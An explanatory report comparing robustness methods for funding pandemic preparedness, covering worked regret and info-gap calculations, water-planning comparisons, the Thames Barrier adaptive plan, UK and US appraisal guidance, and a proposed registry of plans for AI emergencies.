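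Only the expected-loss row directly needs a probability. The other rows replace it with a judgement that can be just as hard to defend. A funder who cannot say whether the named hazard will make up 30 or 60 per cent of arrivals may find it no easier to decide whether to limit losses to 500 or 700.

### Why the same losses give different answers

*Robustness Metrics* (McPhail, Maier and colleagues, 2018) divides the calculation of any robustness measure into up to three steps, which helps show where the methods differ. The analyst may convert each loss into another value, such as a regret or a pass or fail result, then selects the futures that count and combines the figures for those futures into one number. Info-gap analysis fits this scheme if the futures that count are those between the estimate and the nearest failure.

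| Method | Figure used for each future | Futures that count | How the figures combine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | Loss | The worst | Only one figure |
| Minimax regret | Regret | The worst | Only one figure |
| Equal weights | Loss | All | Average |
| Robust Decision Making, counting failures | Pass or fail | All | Share passed |
| Info-gap | Pass or fail | From the estimate out to the first failure | Distance |

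If the named hazard occurs, the generic programme loses 506 and the vaccine loses 110, and the methods treat this difference of 396 differently. It doesn't affect the maximin ranking, because maximin uses only each option's worst loss, and the generic programme loses more than 506 against an unlisted hazard. Under minimax regret, the difference becomes a regret of 396, which is the whole case for putting half the money into the vaccine. With a failure threshold of 700, both options pass against the named hazard, so the difference again has no effect. With a threshold of 500, only the vaccine passes.

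Robust Decision Making can lead to the same choice as maximin. Suppose the funder wants a plan that passes against every hazard and gradually lowers the failure threshold. At 700, any plan with at least 77 per cent in the generic programme passes. At 606 only the all-generic plan passes, and below 606 no plan does. The last plan to pass is the maximin choice, so a funder who insists on passing against every hazard moves closer to that choice as the threshold falls. A funder who instead looks for the plan that passes in the most futures moves the other way, towards the vaccine.

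Real options analysis adds a choice to the table instead of changing the rule for ranking the choices. A platform whose late response prevents 60 per cent of the damage beats the generic programme in every future, so no sensible rule puts money into the generic programme once the platform is available. A maximin funder puts all the money into the platform. Minimax regret puts two-thirds into the platform and one-third into the vaccine, if returns are proportional. With a failure threshold of 500, the platform passes against every hazard, since it loses only 410. These results hold only if the warning is long enough. If the response prevents just 20 per cent of the damage, the platform loses 810 to any hazard and the earlier recommendations return.

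A platform is adaptable capacity, so this counts less against generic preparedness than it may seem to. Spending shifts from measures that work immediately to measures that work after a delay.

### The largest regret and the value of learning the hazard's identity

Regret and the value of information look like separate subjects, but in the worked example they have the same maximum. Suppose a hazard is certain to come, q is the chance that it is the named one, and x is the share of the budget that goes to the vaccine. The regret is 396(1 − x) if the named hazard comes and 404x if an unlisted one does, so the expected regret is

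r(x, q) = 396q(1 − x) + 404(1 − q)x

A funder who learned the hazard's identity before spending, and lost no protection by waiting, would always choose the best programme and have no regret. The value of learning is therefore the lowest expected regret that a funder can reach without learning. For a given q this comes from putting everything into one programme:

value of learning = the smaller of 396q and 404(1 − q)

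At q = 0.2 it is 79, as in the real options calculation. It reaches its maximum of 199.98 at q = 0.505, where the two terms are equal. The minimax regret, achieved by putting 49.5 per cent of the budget in the vaccine, is also 199.98.

The equality follows from the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. Imagine a game in which the funder chooses x to make the expected regret small and an opponent chooses q to make it large. The theorem applies because r is linear in x when q is fixed, and linear in q when x is fixed:

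min over x of max over q of r(x, q) = max over q of min over x of r(x, q)

On the left, the opponent sees x and then puts all the probability on whichever hazard causes more regret, so this side is the smallest maximum regret the funder can achieve. On the right, the funder sees q and then picks the better programme, so this side is the largest possible value of learning.

At x = 0.495, the expected regret is 199.98 whatever q is, so the funder can guarantee that it goes no higher. At q = 0.505, it is 199.98 whatever x is, so the opponent can guarantee that it goes no lower. Because these two limits are equal, neither side can guarantee itself a better result.

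If a hazard is certain, it is worth paying at most about $200 billion to learn early which of these two hazards is coming, whatever the value of q. If the chance of a hazard is 10 per cent, the limit is roughly $20 billion. If a proposal for a surveillance system includes a larger benefit from better targeting alone, it must contain a mistake or rely on options that are not in the table.

The equality also shows a weakness of minimax regret. The rule leads to the split that suits a funder with q = 0.505, the value at which ignorance adds most to the expected loss. Someone who thinks q is about 0.2 expects to lose 586 with the generic programme and 707 with the split, so following the rule raises their expected loss by 121. That is a large increase to accept as protection against being wrong about q, though someone with no idea what q is cannot know that they are accepting it.

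If the funder cannot divide the money, the equality no longer holds, because the best undivided option has a largest regret of 396 and the value of learning still never exceeds 200. Choosing at random, with a 49.5 per cent chance of picking the vaccine, would restore the equality on average. However, the actual regret would be either zero or about 400, and few funders could defend this procedure to an auditor.

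### Published comparisons

Researchers have compared several of these methods on real or realistic problems, mostly in water and climate policy. The results depend a good deal on the problem.

Jim Hall, Robert Lempert and colleagues compared Robust Decision Making with info-gap analysis in a 2012 paper on greenhouse gas emissions. They used DICE, a model that links the economy to the climate, modified so that the Atlantic Ocean's overturning circulation could collapse, at great economic cost, if carbon dioxide passed an unknown threshold. A draft of the paper covered four emissions strategies and 2,662 futures. They found that the two methods led to "similar but not identical policy recommendations", although the methods differ in the order of their steps and in how they treat gains, losses and imprecise probabilities.

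Sniedovich reviewed the draft in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory*. Besides repeating his complaint that info-gap analysis looks only near the estimate, he noted that four strategies and 2,662 futures are few enough to check every case. He also could not reproduce the results, because the paper did not specify the function that turned each future into a reward. Both criticisms seem fair, and they weaken the finding that the methods nearly agree, since a complete check might have shown closer agreement or a real difference.

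In water planning, Matrosov, Woods and Harou (2013) found that Robust Decision Making and info-gap analysis picked different plans as best. The most detailed comparison available is *Comparison of Robust Optimization and Info-Gap Methods for Water Resource Management* (Roach, Kapelan and colleagues, 2016), which compares info-gap analysis with robust optimisation for a water-stressed area of Sussex in southern England. In robust optimisation, a search algorithm looks for plans that pass in as many futures as possible for their cost. Robust Decision Making is a different method, but it also counts the futures in which a plan passes.

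Roach and colleagues combined 72 projections of water supply with four of demand, which gave 288 futures over 50 years. A plan passed in a future if its risk of water shortage was no worse than the area had experienced in the previous 50 years, and its robustness was the share of futures in which it passed. For the info-gap analysis, they generated 28,000 plans at random and ranked the futures by severity. They then tested each plan from the middle of the ranking outwards until it failed in every direction.

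The info-gap plans cost more than the optimisation's plans at every level of robustness. An info-gap plan had to cost over £60 million to be robust to even 2 per cent of the futures, and none of the cheapest info-gap plans had a robustness between 20 and 60 per cent. Info-gap analysis often favoured building a large new reservoir at the start, while the optimisation favoured a cheaper scheme for reusing treated wastewater, with more sources added later.

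Roach and colleagues trace much of the gap to how the futures are ranked. A drought that is mild overall can have its worst months early, before a plan's new supplies are ready. The info-gap search stops when the plan fails in that future, so more severe futures in which the plan would have passed never count. This blocking effect illustrates the problem with local measures. It also means that part of the cost gap comes from the scoring, because an info-gap plan gets credit only for futures that the search reaches, whereas an optimised plan gets credit for every future in which it passes.

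Their other results are more reassuring. Starting the info-gap search from a mild or a severe future instead of the middle one made little difference, especially for the more robust plans. In the worked example, by contrast, lowering the estimated match from 1 to 0.3 rules out the vaccine at a tolerable loss of 700. The results probably differ because a plan that works in most futures works at every starting point, while the vaccine works only near one. Two projects, a new river abstraction point with a small reservoir and a pipeline to refill an existing reservoir, appeared in every low-cost plan with more than 60 per cent robustness, whichever method produced it. The local water company had built the abstraction point by 2015.

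Differences also arise within a single method. *How Should Robustness Be Defined for Water Systems Planning under Change?* (2015) varies how planners generate options, sample futures and define robustness in a water-supply problem in the Research Triangle of North Carolina, and these choices led to substantially different plans. According to McPhail and colleagues, the study compared two regret measures with two based on meeting a standard, and the regret measures tended to agree with each other. That fits the three-step scheme, since measures that convert losses in the same way start from the same figures.

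In 2016, Giuliani and Castelletti compared five decision rules for Lake Como in Italy, whose operator has to balance flood protection against water for irrigation. The rules were maximin, minimax regret, the Hurwicz rule, equal weights and maximax, which is based only on the best outcome. McPhail and colleagues report that analysts in this study underestimated how well the system would perform when they used a rule that did not match the operator's real preferences. But they also cite a 2007 study by Lempert and Collins, which found that expected utility, a precautionary rule and Robust Decision Making gave similar results.

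Even adaptive plans give up some performance in the expected future to gain robustness. Bartholomew and Kwakkel (2020), in *On considering robustness in the search phase of Robust Decision Making*, tested three variants of the method on an imaginary town that must decide how much pollution to release into a shallow lake, where too much would tip the lake permanently into a worse state. The earlier a variant brought many futures into the search for plans, the more robust the plans were and the worse they did in any single reference future. Rules that adjusted the pollution over time raised robustness but did not reduce this loss of performance. In the worked example, a funder who chooses the generic programme likewise loses an extra 396 if the named hazard arrives as expected.

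*How robust is a robust policy?* (2016) recommends using several robustness measures at once. It also suggests reporting a plan's average result separately from its spread, because a single figure hides the trade-off between them. McPhail, Maier and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance framework and software for understanding and achieving system robustness*, give a procedure in which the analyst ranks the plans under several measures and several sets of futures. If the ranking stays the same, the choice is easy. Otherwise, the decision-makers have to choose the measure that reflects what they care about, and they may find that no plan is clearly the most robust.

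None of these comparisons involves a pandemic. Water planners disagree about rainfall and demand, but they can calculate fairly well what a reservoir does. A preparedness funder can't do that for vaccines or clean air, so the rankings in these studies are probably more stable than a ranking of those two options would be.

### How far the case for generic preparedness rests on two assumptions

In the worked example, most of the money goes to generic capacity under maximin, Robust Decision Making with a limit of 700, and info-gap analysis with a low estimated match. Equal weights also favour it slightly. Minimax regret gives generic capacity half the budget when there is one named hazard and the whole budget when there are two unrelated ones. The exceptions occur when a strict standard is combined with confidence in the named hazard, or when the named hazard makes up more than half of arrivals.

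The methods all use the same loss table, so their agreement is not independent support. Their results depend heavily on one guess in that table, that the generic programme prevents 40 per cent of the damage from an unlisted hazard. The next table lowers that figure and keeps the programme's 50 per cent protection against the named hazard.

| Protection against an unlisted hazard | Maximin | Equal weights | Generic share under minimax regret | Lowest failure threshold at which the generic programme passes everywhere |
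|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Generic | Generic | 50.5% | 606 |
| 20% | Generic | Vaccine | 34% | 806 |
| 10% | Generic | Vaccine | 21% | 906 |
| 0% | Buy nothing | Vaccine | None | 1,006 |

The equal-weights result is the most fragile, because it changes as soon as the protection falls below 38.8 per cent, a drop that no study of clean air or masks could detect. Under minimax regret the generic share shrinks gradually, which is an advantage when the input is a guess. The maximin result hardly changes until the programme is almost useless.

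The info-gap ranking can also reverse when generic protection is weaker. With an estimated match of 1 and a tolerable loss of 700, a generic programme that gives 40 per cent protection keeps losses within that limit however wrong the estimate is. At 20 per cent protection, it does so only for errors up to 0.65, compared with 0.66 for the vaccine. The platform also compares better at this level, because it has to prevent only a little over 20 per cent of the damage from an unlisted hazard to beat the generic programme.

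The other assumption is that effects are proportional to spending. If half the money buys more or less than half the effect, the results for the half-and-half mixture change.

| What half the money buys | Loss, no hazard | Loss, named hazard | Loss, unlisted hazard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each effect | 8 | 308 | 808 | 202 |
| No vaccine, half the generic effect | 8 | 758 | 808 | 648 |
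| 80% of each effect | 8 | 176 | 688 | 82 |

The last row assumes that each programme reduces the damage the other leaves. The vaccine prevents 72 per cent of the damage from the named hazard, and the generic programme prevents 40 per cent of what remains.

If half a vaccine budget buys no vaccine, the choice under minimax regret is between the two pure options. The generic programme's maximum regret is only 8 lower, so a funder should treat the two as tied. If returns fall as spending rises, the mixture has the smallest maximum regret by a wide margin, the lowest equal-weights average (291, against 373 for the generic programme) and a loss below 700 against every hazard. Only the maximin funder still puts everything into the generic programme, because its worst-case loss is 606, against 688 for the mixture.

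CEPI's survey of experts pointed to falling returns within one type of technology, but the pattern may differ among the items in a whole budget. Small purchases of masks and air filters probably give good results, while a vaccine needs enough money to finish its trials. A funder could therefore pay for one complete vaccine and spend the rest on generic measures, a split that the proportional formula does not describe.

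### A hazard that defeats every generic measure

If the original table also included a hazard that does 1,000 of damage whatever the funder has bought, the losses in that future would be 1,000 for doing nothing, 1,006 for the generic programme and 1,010 for the vaccine.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Maximin | All generic | Buy nothing |
| Equal weights | Generic, by 4 | Generic, by 4 |
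| Minimax regret | 50.5% generic | 50.5% generic |
| Robust Decision Making, failure above 700 | Plans with at least 77% generic pass everywhere | No plan passes everywhere, and every plan has one more failure |
| Info-gap, estimated match 0.3, tolerable loss 700 | Generic survives any error, vaccine fails | Generic survives errors up to the new hazard, vaccine fails |
| Real options | Platform beats doing nothing if the chance of a hazard is above 0.7% | Above 1.3%, if half of all hazards are of this kind |

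Maximin leads to the worst choice here, because the funder gives up 394 of protection against the unlisted hazard to save 6. The new hazard barely affects minimax regret, since damage that no plan can avoid cancels out of every regret. The info-gap result depends on how far from the estimate the analyst places the new hazard. Every plan fails once the set of futures is large enough to include that hazard, so no plan's robustness can exceed that distance. Plans that used to differ may tie, but none overtakes another. The platform keeps its advantage over the generic programme, because a funder who sees that a vaccine will not work can withhold the second payment of 6.

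The rankings change much more if generic measures fail against the hazard but a more specific measure works. For example, only a food-safety programme could stop the foodborne hazard, which led the minimax-regret funder to split the money between food safety and the vaccine. Maximin puts 69 per cent of the budget into the generic programme and 31 per cent into food safety, with a worst loss of about 730. Weighting the four futures equally puts the whole budget into the generic programme, which has an average loss of 531, against 535 for either of the other programmes. With a failure threshold of 700, no plan passes in all four futures, and the threshold has to rise to about 730 before one does.

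The minimax-regret plan gives the funder no protection against an unlisted airborne hazard and would lose 1,010 if one came. The all-generic plan would lose 1,006 to the foodborne hazard. The maximin plan gives up some protection against each of these hazards and would lose about 730 to either.

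## Turning the analysis into a funded plan and checking it

A planner should first check whether the choice between options is close. If every informed estimate lies on the same side of the break-even value, the planner doesn't need a further method. If the estimates fall on both sides, the planner can choose a method based on the available evidence, standards, models, or time. The table below gives a starting point.

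| What the planner has | Method | Sign that the method does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Upper and lower limits on the probabilities | Minimax regret over that range | Experts refuse to give limits |
| An estimate backed by tests, and a firm standard | Info-gap analysis | Another credible estimate reverses the ranking |
| A model that can run thousands of times, and a firm standard | Robust Decision Making | The least reliable part of the model is the effect of the spending |
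| Time to learn before most of the damage occurs | Real options | The useful information arrives with the damage |
| Only a loss table | Minimax regret | The recommended split pays for half a vaccine |

A standard is firm if it comes from outside the analysis, such as a legal level of flood protection or the number of beds in a country's hospitals. A funder preparing for unlisted hazards usually has little more than a loss table and some warning time. With these, minimax regret can give a rough split of the money, and real options analysis can show how much of it to hold back. Robust Decision Making can still show what makes the plan fail, even if nobody trusts the count of failures.

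### Adaptive pathways

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, published by Marjolijn Haasnoot, Jan Kwakkel and two colleagues in 2013, is a procedure for turning such results into a timetable. Planners start with a standard and a list of actions that could meet it. For each action, they work out the conditions in which it would no longer do so, such as a certain rise in sea level. They then use projections to estimate a range of dates when those conditions could occur, earlier if change is fast and later if it is slow.

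Next, the planners join the actions into sequences, called pathways, and note which later actions each earlier one leaves open. They choose a first action, plus any cheap steps that keep the other pathways open. Finally they choose *signposts*, the measurements that somebody will watch, and *triggers*, the values at which the next step begins. A trigger has to allow enough time for that step:

latest decision date = date the current protection becomes inadequate − time needed to plan and build its replacement

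The planners can disagree about how likely each projection is, as long as they agree on which measurements would show that change is fast.

### The Thames estuary plan

London's tidal flood defences include 330 kilometres of walls and embankments and the Thames Barrier, whose gates close against storm tides. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, published a plan for adapting these defences. Under current projections, according to the Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier*, the barrier will stop giving the required protection in 2070. The Agency has seven options, from upgrading the barrier to building a new one downstream with two sets of gates and locks. It has to choose by 2040 because design and construction take many years.

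Four of the options have a very similar balance of costs and benefits, so the Agency has kept them all open. Until it chooses, it needs rights to the land for every option, which makes securing land a real option. Land in the estuary is in great demand, and the two areas under consideration for a new barrier cover 4 and 7 square kilometres.

The Environment Agency reviews its signposts every five years and updates the plan every ten. The signposts include sea level, the number of homes and businesses, and the condition of the defences, and the Agency also follows new climate projections and changes in government policy. Its *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* sets out what the first full review changed. The deadline for raising the walls upstream of the barrier moved from 2065 to 2050, and the deadline for choosing a barrier option moved from 2050 to 2040. The Agency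 also raised its estimate of the time needed to plan the downstream upgrades from 5 years to 10 to 15 years. The required heights stay the same when a deadline moves, so landowners know how high a wall to plan for even if its date is uncertain.

The dates may have to move again. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported, according to 72news.ru's *Лондон решил досрочно возвести новую дамбу от наводнений*, that the barrier may need replacing between 2050 and 2060. Unnamed officials said that heavy use had worn it out faster than expected and interfered with repairs. The gates have closed more than 220 times since 1983, and officials expect 50 closures a year by 2035. The published plan allows 30 years between choosing an option and having it in operation. On that schedule, the Agency would have to choose by 2030 to have a new barrier in 2060, and should have chosen in 2020 to have one in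 2050.

If the report is right, wear will end the barrier's useful life before rising sea levels do. The Environment Agency had some warning of this. Its *Taking an adaptive approach* records that the ten-year review in 2021 concluded the Agency needed to understand better how to manage the barrier's closures. Planners who use pathways should therefore ask what could end an action's useful life besides the condition they are watching most closely.

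### A pathway for the worked example

An outbreak can grow from a few cases to millions within months, so a preparedness funder needs faster triggers than the Thames planners do. The funder also has to budget for upkeep. In the worked example, the vaccine platform costs $4 billion now and $6 billion when a hazard comes. That uses the whole $10 billion budget, but ten years of upkeep would cost another $3.3 billion. To stay within the budget, the funder has to build the platform at three-quarters of its planned size.

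| Part of the plan | Cost ($ billion) | What starts it | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build the platform | 3 | Nothing, the funder builds it now | The funder |
| Upkeep and a yearly exercise | 2.5 over ten years | The calendar | A named operator |
| Design and test a vaccine | 0.45 | A new pathogen spreading between people in two countries | A duty officer, the same day |
| Full production | 4.05 | Confirmation that the pathogen is spreading widely | The funder's board, within a week |

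If effects are proportional to spending, the smaller platform prevents 45 per cent of the damage instead of 60, leaving a loss of about 560. That is still lower than the generic programme's 606 against an unlisted hazard, but higher than its 506 against the named one. The earlier comparison, in which the full-sized platform did better than the generic programme in every future, left out upkeep, which both would need.

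The funder also has to decide how strong a signal should be before anyone acts on it. Suppose that waiting two weeks for confirmation would lower the protection from 45 to 40 per cent, which is a loss of 50, and that the whole reserve of 4.5 has to be spent at once. If c is the chance that the signal is real, acting immediately is better when

50c > 4.5(1 − c), or c > 8 per cent

So a trigger is still worth acting on even if it is wrong nine times out of ten. But a single false alarm would empty the reserve, so the plan splits the payment. If spending 0.45 on a design is enough to save the two weeks, the threshold falls to 0.9 per cent and a false alarm costs a tenth of the reserve.

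Authority to spend matters as much as the warning. If infections double every week and the board meets only once a quarter, an outbreak could grow about 8,000-fold between meetings. Imperial College London's *Workshop on the Economics of Pandemic Preparedness* (2026) reports that Julia Fitzner of the World Health Organization made the general point at a meeting in Stockholm in June 2026 that a warning is of little use unless the bodies that receive it are prepared to act.

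Regular inspection is the other safeguard, because standing capacity decays while unused. The Environment Agency's *Major improvements to Lymington flood defences completed* (2026) reports that when the agency replaced corroded tidal flaps at Lymington, on England's south coast, its staff also found leaking floats in a valve that controls water levels in the marshes. The flaps were about 18 years old and had reached the end of their design life. A stockpile or production line is likely to have similar hidden faults, which a yearly exercise could reveal before an emergency.

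### United States guidance and Farber's proposal

Circular A-4 sets out how US federal agencies should analyse the costs and benefits of regulations. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office, issued it in 2003 and replaced it with a longer version in November 2023. The Trump administration withdrew the new version in January 2025 (Robinson 2025, *Guidance Is Not Enough*), and the 2003 text applies again.

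The 2003 text has only a short passage on uncertainty that agencies cannot quantify. It allows an agency to present results for several plausible scenarios without giving their probabilities, along with any information that helps readers judge which is most likely. It also suggests doing more research before making a rule, especially when a decision is irreversible or needs a large upfront investment.

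A preparedness budget is spending rather than regulation, so Circular A-94, which covers federal investments, may matter more than A-4. OMB updated A-94 in 2023 along similar lines, and the administration had left the new version in place when Robinson wrote. The draft of A-94 received 50 public comments, compared with 4,492 for the draft of A-4.

The legal scholar Daniel Farber criticised the 2003 text because it does not tell agencies how to build scenarios or what to do with the results. Farber (2022), in *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis*, proposed that agencies consider two techniques. One is Robust Decision Making. The other is a weighted average of the best and worst cases, which economists call α-maxmin. The agency calculates each option's expected loss under every plausible set of probabilities, then combines the two extremes:

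score = α × worst expected loss + (1 − α) × best expected loss

The rule selects the option with the lowest score. It resembles the Hurwicz rule, but it averages expected losses instead of single outcomes, and α is now the weight on the worst case.

In the worked example, suppose again that the named hazard accounts for between 5 and 60 per cent of arrivals. If a hazard comes, the generic programme's expected loss is between 546 and 601, and the specific bet's is between 470 and 965. The funder then prefers the specific bet only if α is below about 17 per cent. Unlike the Hurwicz rule, Farber's version includes the damage the bet prevents when the named hazard comes. But it never favours a mixture here, because the score of any mixture lies between the scores of its two parts.

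Farber likes the method because it leaves officials with three questions that the public can understand: which best case is plausible enough to consider, which worst case is, and how much weight to give each. This is an advantage over burying the same judgements in a technical report. But the choice of cases can matter as much as the weight. If officials dismissed any share below 30 per cent as implausible, the specific bet would win for any α up to about 32 per cent. Farber accepts that no single method is best for every situation, and offers these techniques as tools for clarifying a decision.

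### The UK Green Book

UK government departments have to follow HM Treasury's guide to comparing spending proposals, *The Green Book (2026)*, whose current edition took effect in February 2026. It gives a pandemic as an example of a *tail risk*, a rare outcome with extreme costs, and warns that the usual ranges around an estimate often fail to capture such risks. It says analysts should consider tail risks "proportionately" but doesn't explain how to weigh one whose probability is unknown.

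The section on risk recommends scenario analysis and decision trees, and describes real options analysis as useful for projects that are very uncertain or hard to reverse. It warns that real options analysis usually needs probabilities for the scenarios, which can introduce "spurious accuracy". It does not mention minimax regret, Robust Decision Making or info-gap analysis. But analysts must calculate what the Treasury calls *switching values* for every preferred option, meaning the values at which the option stops being worthwhile. That requirement alone would expose many weak business cases for preparedness.

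The climate supplement, Defra's *Accounting for the effects of climate change* (2025), requires a proposal that runs to 2040 or beyond to consider at least two futures, one with 2°C of warming and one with 4°C. This prevents a department from testing its plan only against a convenient future. A similar rule for pandemics could require departments to consider one hazard that existing vaccines match and one that they don't.

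Preparedness planners should check the allowance for catastrophic risk in the discount rate. The rate reduces the value of future benefits by 3.5 per cent a year for the first 30 years, and HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* attributes 1.0 percentage point of that to catastrophic risk. Over 30 years, the allowance alone takes about a quarter off a benefit's value. It is for disasters unconnected with the proposal, but a preparedness programme exists to reduce some of those disasters. An independent review of the discount rate, which HM Treasury (2025) set up after stakeholders raised concerns, published its conclusions on 30 June 2026.

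### A registry of plans for AI emergencies

*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes applying triggers and advance commitments to advanced AI. Mengesha argues that AI developers' safety policies concentrate on prevention and include little about what developers, governments and others would do together if prevention failed. Developers have their own triggers, such as a model reaching a certain level of capability, but each company's triggers mainly govern its own conduct.

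Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry run by a public authority. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a cyberattack that disables safety systems in biological laboratories. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they have set aside. The registry's staff would compare the plans and look for gaps, such as two organisations that each expect the other to act first. Organisations with good plans might gain access to public computing resources or government contracts. Some might also post bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act when their own trigger was met.

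The proposal takes from Robust Decision Making the idea of testing plans against many futures instead of relying on a forecast. It has no model or computed futures, so it doesn't have to invent rules for how companies and governments behave, but it also cannot show how often a set of plans would fail. Mengesha recognises that the scenarios may be too narrow, that organisations may file plans they cannot or will not carry out, and that officials may treat a filed plan as sufficient preparation.

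A company can also change its own commitments. Mengesha says developers' policies contain firm promises to halt when safeguards are missing. In February 2026, however, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, as Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Bonds would make such a change more expensive, but only if the company could not withdraw them along with the promise. The registry is still a proposal, and Mengesha suggests starting with a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

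### A reviewer's checklist

A reviewer with a day to spend on an analysis can look for the following faults.

| Fault | Sign that reveals it | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| The analyst set the failure threshold after seeing the results | The threshold is just above the favoured plan's worst loss, or just below a rival's, and no earlier document contains it | Results at several thresholds |
| Someone added an option to shift the regrets | An option that the funder cannot afford has the lowest loss in some future | The calculation without that option |
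| The list has no unlisted hazard | Every future has a familiar name, or the specific bet helps against every hazard | A future with a match of 0 |
| The analyst assumed that generic measures work | One round figure, with no range and no trial or exercise behind it | The figure at which the recommendation changes |
| Nobody watches the triggers | The plan names no responsible post and has no budget for the measurement | The latest reading and its date |
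| The plan leaves out upkeep | The first year's spending and the reserve add up to the whole budget | The cost of ten quiet years |
| Approval takes longer than the warning | The body that releases the money meets less often than the hazard requires | The time taken in the last exercise |

The threshold is the easiest of these to manipulate. In the worked example, lowering the limit from 610 to 600 is enough to make the generic programme fail against an unlisted hazard. The analyst can best guard against this by recording and dating the thresholds, futures and options before the first calculation.

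Users of Robust Decision Making are supposed to revise their plans after seeing where those plans fail, so new options will naturally appear late, and a later change is not proof of bad faith. The reviewer should check that the funder could buy each new option and that the threshold did not change at the same time.

The estimated effect of generic measures takes the most persistence to check, because a reviewer may find no evidence to compare it with. The Green Book tells departments to reduce their estimates of benefits according to how far past estimates turned out to be wrong. Few funders have a record of past errors for clean air or flexible factories. Exercises and local trials can start to build one, and until then the analyst should show what the recommendation would be if the effect were half the assumed size.

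### Whether these analyses change decisions

The Thames plan gives the clearest evidence that monitoring can change a decision, because the reviews brought forward one deadline by 15 years and another by 10. But the evidence is limited. The Environment Agency is reporting on its own plan, and nobody can know what planners would have decided under a conventional plan with the same sea-level data. The Agency has not yet had to choose a new barrier, which is its most expensive decision. Planners of the Colorado River study must also wait to learn whether their measures work.

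Official requirements often have less effect than their wording suggests. Robinson, who has worked on regulatory analyses for over 40 years, says that agencies often ignore parts of Circular A-4. Many analyses of major regulations lack reasonably complete estimates of costs and benefits, and some contain no figures for benefits. She isn't sure whether the main cause is a lack of time, data or skill, weak enforcement, or fear of undermining a policy the administration prefers. If agencies don't consistently do ordinary cost-benefit analysis, a new paragraph recommending Robust Decision Making is unlikely to change much without money for training and data.

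The link between analysis and decisions is even weaker in pandemic funding. The Pandemic Fund's *Global Health Security and the Elusive Economic Lens*, written by an advisory council to that international fund, says that finance ministries still have no practical, widely trusted tool for comparing preparedness investments. Some of the council's contributors come from drug companies and an insurer and might gain from more spending, but researchers made similar complaints at the Stockholm workshop. Fitzner said that many sophisticated models during Covid-19 did not address the decisions policymakers faced. Participants also warned that judging preparedness by its short-run results can undervalue the ability to act later.

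Some researchers are trying to close this gap. At the same workshop, Patrick Doohan presented software that would let the UK Health Security Agency and the Treasury link their disease and economic models while each kept its own. Janetta Skarp presented estimates that even a fairly small stockpile of Ebola vaccine could greatly reduce the risk of a severe outbreak in north-eastern Congo, and might save money overall. Her analysis could directly inform a purchase, but it covers one vaccine against one known disease, the easiest kind of preparation to evaluate.

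Nobody seems to have compared funders who used these methods with similar funders who did not, and disasters are too rare for their outcomes to show soon whether the methods help. A funder could still collect evidence in years without a disaster by recording, each time a trigger is reached, whether anyone noticed, how long the decision took and whether the money was released.
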